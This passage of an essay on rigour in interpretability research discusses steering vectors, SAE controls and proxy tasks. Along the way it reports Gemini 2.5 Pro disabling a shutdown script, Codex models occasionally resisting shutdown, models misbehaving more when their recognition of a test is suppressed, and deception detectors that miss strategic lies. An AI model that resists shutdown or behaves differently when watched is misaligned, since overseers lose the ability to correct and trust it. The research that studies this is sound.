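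If researchers tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misconduct, they would be selecting for vectors that cause misconduct in any way, not just by suppressing the recognition of tests. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey optimizes a vector only to suppress that recognition, without using the rate of misconduct to choose it.

### A useful method and a true explanation

A steering vector, like batch normalization, can be useful even if its rationale is wrong. If it brings out hidden misconduct, a tester can investigate the misconduct regardless of what the vector represents.

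But if she reports that the model behaves well *because* it knows it is in a test, she is making a claim about the model's internals. The rise in misconduct from 0% to 8% supports that claim but doesn't establish it. A higher rate would not help much, since a vector that directly encourages misconduct could also produce one.

Failure on a practical task can also make a correct explanation look wrong. The explanation that a network does modular addition using angles seems to be right, but it doesn't help anyone add numbers. If researchers had judged it by whether it improved accuracy on sums, they would have rejected it. Similarly, an SAE could find a network's real features and still do worse than other methods at detecting harmful requests, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

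The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can reward understanding directly. The researcher uses her explanation to predict what will happen in a case she hasn't seen, and then checks. One of the team's examples is finding a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. The team's only requirement is that the prediction not be purely about interpretability's own concepts. It considers showing that a vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail to be stronger evidence than showing that a feature looks right and has some causal effect.

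The second kind of evidence is easier to check, but it still needs a comparison with rival explanations. Bayes' rule shows how much one successful prediction is worth:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the explanation is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

Suppose a result has a 95% chance under one explanation. Observing it raises the odds of that explanation over a rival by a factor of only about 1.06 if the result has a 90% chance under the rival, but by a factor of 9.5 if it has a 10% chance. In the table above, both explanations predict misconduct when someone subtracts the whole vector, so that experiment can't distinguish them. They make different predictions in the last row, and an experiment that removed only the recognition of a test would distinguish them.

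### Predictions that can fail

The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance comes close to this ideal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer when a message warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, since it couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. If so, a clear instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence should end the resistance, whereas a self-preserving model would still have a reason to resist. When the team added this instruction, Gemini always complied.

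The result is strong evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but it is also consistent with a weak drive that gives way to a firm order. It also may not hold for other models. The team notes that another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models, which specialize in programming, still occasionally resisted under the same instruction. The team used no activations in its investigation, and says it no longer believes that looking inside a model makes research inherently more rigorous.

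A similar check can refute an interpretation of a feature. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that had been automatically described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99. If it represented the idea of a living room, it should also have worked in French, but its score there fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A performance test in English would have given the feature a high score without revealing that its description was wrong.

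A successful intervention can also count as a prediction if researchers didn't choose the feature for its effect. In another DeepMind project, students studying SAEs found features that seemed to activate on people and places the model knew facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team points out that one could cheat by searching directly for a vector that changes how often the model says "I don't know". This result was more interesting because the search for features hadn't taken those answers into account.

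Jørgensen and Hansen have comparable evidence. They matched features to tags by checking which posts the features were active on, without any steering. They also used each feature's measured effect on the output to select features, but leaving this measure out made little difference. So a description based on where a feature is active often correctly predicted what the model would write about if someone increased that feature. They tuned some settings of the procedure to improve steering, but kept four forums and one of the two layers out of this tuning.

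Predictions like these are stricter tests than most scores, but they usually test only a small part of an explanation. Many different computations could lead from a feature to text about baseball, and correctly predicting the topic doesn't show which one the model uses.

### Objections to judging by tasks

The DeepMind team warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that flags only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. The team recommends repeatedly asking how a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal, and changing the task when that happens. This is sensible, but harder than finding the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, because nobody can yet examine the future models that the proxy stands for.

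Richard Ngo objects, in a comment on the post, that researchers make important discoveries out of curiosity and usually can't say in advance what these will be good for. He asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they thought would work within ten years. The team concedes in the post that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they argue that such research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. They admit that they find this hard to judge, and they don't count how many people do such research.

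Leo Gao replied to the change of strategy four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also argues that people who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. The collapse of HybridNorm in a deeper network supports this argument, if the explanation for the collapse is right. Proxy tasks on current models are least informative about such failures.

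To show that the ambitious approach is advancing, Gao compares circuits. The attention heads in the name circuit have over 1,500 channels in total, 64 in each head. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general text rather than over the task's own prompts. But the new circuits come from models the team trained from scratch to have simple circuits. Gao expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models, but until they do, the comparison shows more about what networks can be like than about the ones people use.

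One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full human understanding is possible, since a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and saw little difference between a more modest version of that goal and the pragmatic approach. Another defended the ambitious work, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal also train it to hide whatever triggers the signal, and that a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead. Neither Gao nor the DeepMind team wants the other's work to end, but they disagree about whether a more faithful circuit counts as progress before it has helped with anything else.

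Ngo also suggested that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning put this aside to optimize measures that were easier to read. He conceded that such a story is easy to construct after the fact. If he is right, deep learning succeeded partly because performance tests let researchers make progress without understanding, which is what interpretability is supposed to supply. Tasks that reward only detection or steering could let interpretability researchers do without understanding too, and leave them with probes and vectors that work for reasons nobody knows. The DeepMind team's tasks about understanding would guard against this, provided researchers choose predictions that a wrong explanation would probably get wrong.

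## What early carelessness saves and what it costs

Finding a test that a wrong explanation would fail takes time, and defenders of careless early work would rather spend that time on the next idea. They can point to deep learning's success, but it is not obvious that carelessness contributed to it.

### Did carelessness help deep learning?

Lipton and Steinhardt disagree with the case for speed but report it fairly. Several people who read their drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent. Exact gradient descent uses every training example for each step, while the stochastic version uses only a small batch. With a million examples and batches of 100, it can take 10,000 rough steps with the computation needed for one exact step, and it tends to lower the loss sooner. Perhaps a field also moves faster by publishing many rough papers than by publishing a few clean ones.

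Rough steps work because their errors cancel. The gradient from a random batch is inaccurate, but on average it equals the exact gradient. Suppose that each of n estimates has an independent random error with variance s², and that all of them share a bias b. The expected squared error of their average is then

b² + s²/n

With s² = 4 and no bias, the expected squared error falls from 4 for a single estimate to 0.04 for the average of a hundred. With a bias of 1, it falls from 5 to 1.04, and more estimates can never bring it below 1. Performance tests kept the shared bias in deep learning fairly small, except where many teams used the same badly tuned baseline. But interpreting neurons from the ten sentences that activate them most biases researchers towards readable themes, and a hundred papers that use this method will share that bias.

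The best historical example in favor of speed is the 2012 AlexNet paper, which proposed several techniques at once without ablating any of them. Researchers later found some of the techniques unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that it was perhaps not worth waiting for ablations. But AlexNet's inventors did test their network on photographs it had not seen, so the score was valid even though nobody knew which techniques had produced it.

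The Adam optimizer, a forerunner of AdamW, is a similar case. The paper that introduced Adam included a proof that it converges on problems simpler than training neural networks, and other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. The optimizer still worked, so the mistake did engineers little harm.

Lipton and Steinhardt answer that much of the field's loose culture is a result of its success, not a cause. They say many of the papers behind that success reported careful experiments, for example on how to search for good settings, how different activation functions behave, and why pre-training without labels helped. They also mention a 2009 study of research on search engines and similar systems, which found that researchers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines and that their many reported improvements added up to little. That field had performance tests too, so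 such tests are not enough to make carelessness harmless.

Neither side has measured how early carelessness affected the pace of progress. A few careful papers don't show that deep learning would have been slower without them, and AlexNet doesn't show how much time its inventors saved. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) provide some later evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want more theory, which makes it more credible when they concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. But they also attribute much of the past decade's rapid progress to researchers organizing their work around agreed benchmark tasks, which is a kind of discipline.

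Simon and colleagues also describe a case where theory has begun to reduce trial and error. In an ordinary transformer, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. A theory of very wide networks gives rules for scaling the settings with width so that the best learning rate hardly changes, which lets engineers find it on a small model and reuse it at larger sizes. They concede that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths. So deep learning did benefit from trying things before anyone could explain them, but there is much less evidence that it benefited from careless measurement.

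### What loose exploration saves

The strongest reason to allow loose work in interpretability is that it can produce hypotheses to test. Somebody had to notice that a unit in InceptionV1 seemed to detect curves before anyone could test whether it did. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that high standards can delay original ideas, which are more likely to be unusual and speculative. In economics, for example, strict reviewing can keep a paper from publication for years. They would rather people broke their rules than withheld an idea that couldn't be shared otherwise.

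Exploration also produces unplanned results. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking has little direct practical importance because it appears mainly in small artificial tasks. But studying it led one team to notice numerical instabilities in softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and to design a more stable version.

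In a dialogue from late 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda debated two sceptics, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, about how much freedom such work should have. He suggested that a research direction may only need to seem promising, even if he can't say exactly why, as long as it gets some feedback from reality. The sceptics wanted a research approach to have either a measure of usefulness that improves over time or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful, but they did not demand a complete plan. They were also willing to support methods that can't yet compete with simpler ones, provided that somebody eventually compares the two.

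A researcher can explore loosely and still reach reliable conclusions if she tests them separately. Suppose she looks at 50 neurons, each with a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so finding a pattern means very little. But if she then checks the neuron where she found it on new texts, an accidental pattern has only a 5% chance of appearing again. The check takes one more experiment and doesn't restrict how she explores. New texts from the same source, however, protect her only against accidents, not against illusions like the song titles in BERT.

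To show what can happen without such a test, Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the weights of some networks and counted how many were prime. The count closely tracked performance on test data in an example of grokking and in an example of double descent, where the test loss falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. One could make up a story about hidden arithmetic in the training data to explain this. The theory fits every case they examined, so only testing its predictions on other networks could show that it is worthless.

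### What it costs

Whether a check is worth running depends on its price and on the damage it could prevent. Let p be the chance that a finding is false, d the chance that the check would reveal this, C the number of days other people would lose by believing it, and c the number of days the check takes. The check saves time on average if

p × d × C > c

Lipton and Steinhardt say that their standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. Suppose a check takes 3 days and would expose half of all false findings, and that each false finding wastes 90 days of other researchers' time. The check then saves time on average if the finding has more than about a 7% chance of being false, and interpretability findings generally do.

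The calculation might give a different answer for AlexNet. Suppose ablating its techniques would have taken 70 days, there was a 50% chance of finding something useless, and copying the useless parts wasted 20 days of other people's time. Ablation would then have saved others an expected 10 days, far less than the 70 it took, so the inventors were right to publish without it. These numbers are invented, but the difference in C is realistic. A useless technique wastes some effort in a network that works anyway, whereas people who build on a false explanation may have to discard everything they built.

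The formula also doesn't show an incentive problem: researchers have to spend their own time checking for mistakes that would harm other people. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that success makes this worse, because authors with strong results may feel free to add unsupported explanations of them, and reviewers may feel they have to accept the paper anyway.

False findings also reduce the value of true ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that leading researchers check their work thoroughly in-house, but that readers have no such assurance about the rest of the field, so valuable findings go unused, particularly in applications that need strong safety guarantees. It proposes that researchers keep reviewing papers after publication, because a result that seems valid can soon look very different. It also mentions that a group called Second Look Research has begun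 to replicate studies centrally. It is hard to know how many good findings have gone unused, but the problem is plausible, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a circuit analysis was done carefully.

The most serious harm arises when someone uses a wrong explanation to decide whether a system is safe. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable findings about circuits can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. If an explanation wrongly suggests that a model is honest, testers may stop looking for deception. The opposite mistake is easier to catch, because testers can construct situations where a supposedly deceptive model should deceive them and see that it doesn't.

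Even a partly correct explanation can be dangerous. In the dialogue with Nanda, the sceptics estimated that an explanation must preserve about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a crude word-frequency baseline to describe a model better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserves 90% might therefore cover only abilities that a weaker, less worrying model also has. They said the 98% figure needed checking. Nanda found the point compelling, but thought GPT-4's advantage might come from a few crucial places that researchers could study directly. He also suspected that some of the missing performance was due to clumsy ablation rather than a hidden algorithm.

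### How long corrections took

Defenders of loose work can reply that false findings get corrected anyway. The table shows when four claims from earlier sections appeared and when strong evidence against each followed. The dates are approximate because people often doubted a claim before anyone tested it experimentally.

| Claim | Appeared | Contrary evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
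| Batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift | 2015 | 2018 | Controlled experiments by another team |
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a classifier has learned | 2014 | 2018 | Control with random weights, by another team |
| High automated scores show that an SAE found something the network learned | 2023 | 2025 | Control with random weights, by another team |
| SAE features make probes more reliable on unfamiliar data | 2023–2024 | 2025 | Performance test, by a team that had expected the claim to hold |

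A performance test corrected only one of the four claims, the one about probes, which was itself about performance. The other three, including the one about batch normalization, were about why something works or what it represents, and correcting them took controlled experiments. Deep learning's benchmarks kept the false explanation of batch normalization from harming engineers' work, but they didn't expose it, just as interpretability's usual scores didn't expose the edge detectors.

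The claims about SAEs met strong contrary evidence sooner than the other two, and some people had checked for problems from the start. Anthropic's first report on SAEs included a control with random weights. In a comment under Nanda's dialogue, a researcher working with Aaron Mueller and David Bau described a similar control on a small Pythia model. Most features of the randomized network were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern. The clearest features each responded to a single word. When the team kept the trained table that turns words into vectors, the best features responded to a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

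Another commenter recalled that the automated scores in Anthropic's report had been less clear. The trained and random networks scored similarly, and the trained one came out ahead only after some correction for features that respond to a single token. In hindsight, this was an early sign of what Heap and colleagues found in larger models. Researchers had the right control in 2023, but its results were reassuring when they judged the features by eye and ambiguous on the automated score that most of them later relied on.

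Four claims are too few to show that corrections are getting faster. The table also leaves out false interpretations that nobody has retested, since they have no correction time. Even a quick challenge doesn't always settle a question. The two conflicting explanations of how small networks carry out mathematical operations appeared in 2023 and 2024, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses them to argue that the field needs better review.

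*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) gives another example of a quick challenge. The name circuit's discoverers presented it at a conference in 2023 without stating the assumptions behind their causal claim, and a year later Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can produce illusions. The example is weaker than it looks, because the discoverers had mostly intervened on whole components. It shows that hidden assumptions can matter, but it doesn't show that the circuit was wrong.

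Lipton and Steinhardt agree that such problems correct themselves, but add that this happens through a community arguing about its standards. The record fits this view. Researchers in or near the field exposed each mistake within about four years. But a control with random weights cast doubt on saliency maps in 2018, and seven years later the same control cast doubt on the scores for SAEs. If the lesson had spread, anyone introducing a new score would have run the control on large models before others came to depend on the score.

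Correction can also come too late to save anything. Lipton and Steinhardt mention N-rays, a research area that emerged soon after the discovery of X-rays and disappeared once researchers established that N-rays do not exist. SAEs are in a much better position, since they have some uses and their features plainly respond to something.

### Does being "pre-paradigmatic" excuse anything?

People often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed concepts, methods and standards. If so, it seems unfair to blame researchers for breaking rules that don't exist yet. But Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued in June 2025 that the field never was pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited nearly everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of simple neural networks as models of the mind.

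Interpretability took from neuroscience the idea that networks represent things and that many units can share in a representation, along with many of its methods. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel were already looking for the stimuli that most excite a neuron. Neuroscientists also disable parts of brains by cooling or burning them, much as interpretability researchers ablate attention heads. Even the standards for a publishable result are similar. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

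Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding any was a contribution. That wave ran into trouble because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had perhaps known since 1998. The second wave began in 2022 and adopted SAEs, whose basic idea neuroscientists had published in the 1990s. He thinks a new crisis began in 2025, and that the disappointing probes of Smith and colleagues at DeepMind were the last of the problems that led to it.

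If Sharkey is right, the field inherited warnings along with its methods. The dead salmon study dates from 2009 and the microprocessor study from 2017, so a researcher who borrows an analysis from neuroscience can't claim that nobody knew it could mislead.

Sharkey himself draws a weaker conclusion. He calls his claim partly subjective and accepts that the field may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning. He also doubts that the question matters much for what researchers should do. He thinks knowing more neuroscience might have saved them some time, but not a huge amount.

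His commenters disagreed about the history and the word. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were not clearly separate. They also thought some of the parallels were superficial, since nearly every science learns about things by turning them up or down. Another commenter wanted to keep a word for fields that have no good paradigm for the questions that matter most. A third was willing to say that the field lacks good paradigms, but didn't see what the word adds.

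Another commenter wrote that researchers have been sloppy with words such as "feature", "representation" and "circuit", but that this is excusable, and arguably even a good idea, while they understand so little. The commenter has a point. Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems of 2026, and defining it early might have committed everyone to the wrong definition. But Lipton and Steinhardt note that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, so papers that seem to discuss the same thing may be about different concepts.

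The harshest reply came from a commenter who thought the field had ignored years of research on explaining machine learning models and then repeated that research's mistakes. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs had failed, and was more troubled by how long it took anyone to point it out. That complaint is overstated, given the controls of 2023, but what happened to those controls later supports it.

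The lack of a paradigm can excuse a researcher for not being able to define a feature or not knowing which metric to trust, but not for leaving out a comparison with a random network, which requires no agreed definitions. If the method gives the same result on a network that has learned nothing, the result isn't evidence of learning under any definition.

Mature fields can also produce unreliable findings. Psychology was a century old when a large study in 2015 suggested that many of its published findings might not be reproducible. Méloux and colleagues note that psychologists responded by registering their plans in advance, having journals review studies before the results were known, using larger samples and correcting for the number of tests. Psychologists could make these changes without first agreeing on a theory of the mind.

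### Safeguards that cost little

The easiest safeguard is to label speculation. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique against overfitting, compares it at length to sexual reproduction, but only in a section headed "Motivation". Readers could use dropout without believing the comparison. If Ioffe and Szegedy had also labeled their claims about internal covariate shift as speculation, later authors would have had less reason to call it "well-known" that the shift makes networks hard to train. Readers still would not have known that the explanation was doubtful, but they would have known that nobody had tested it.

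A control experiment can reveal a mistake. Running Guided Backpropagation on a network with random weights would have shown in 2014 that the method was acting as an edge detector, and would have taken only a few more pictures. The same control on a larger language model would have shown that high automated scores do not require training. Comparing BERT's neurons with random directions would have shown that a theme among ten sentences means little. None of these controls would have settled whether the translation model's neuron stands for "doctor" or "male".

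Choosing a strong baseline takes almost as little effort. It would have prevented some of the false gains over the LSTM, and the brief period when SAE probes seemed to perform better because they had access to more of the text. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers encourage such work by asking whether they might have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. By that standard, a paper that reports one simple improvement and two failures should rank above one that combines three ideas for the same gain.

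Researchers can also state their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* asks them to say in a paper's abstract whether a claim is causal and what it depends on, to test at least one assumption, and to explain what would change if that assumption failed. For the name circuit, this might have meant reporting early that the faithfulness score depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activations, which Miller and colleagues had to work out later.

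Stating a prediction beforehand takes a few sentences and an honest date, and it makes it harder to weaken the claim after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues find that mechanistic studies offer refutable hypotheses more often than older interpretability work did, but that many of their interpretations still fall short. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks before the analysis and credits them with three of its most useful results, because they made failures clear and hard to argue away. One of these results was that attribution patching, a fast estimate of an intervention's effects, became negatively correlated with the measured effects late in training.

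A prediction helps only if it could show that the explanation is wrong. Someone who predicted that neuron 221 would respond to more Quora questions about songs would have been right, but would have learned nothing about how it responds to text from Wikipedia. The theory of prime numbers would probably have failed on the next network.

Ioffe and Szegedy could have predicted in 2015 that batch normalization would stop helping if someone made the activations unstable again after each normalization layer. Santurkar and colleagues later tested this with little more than an ordinary image classifier, a set of small photographs and some random noise.
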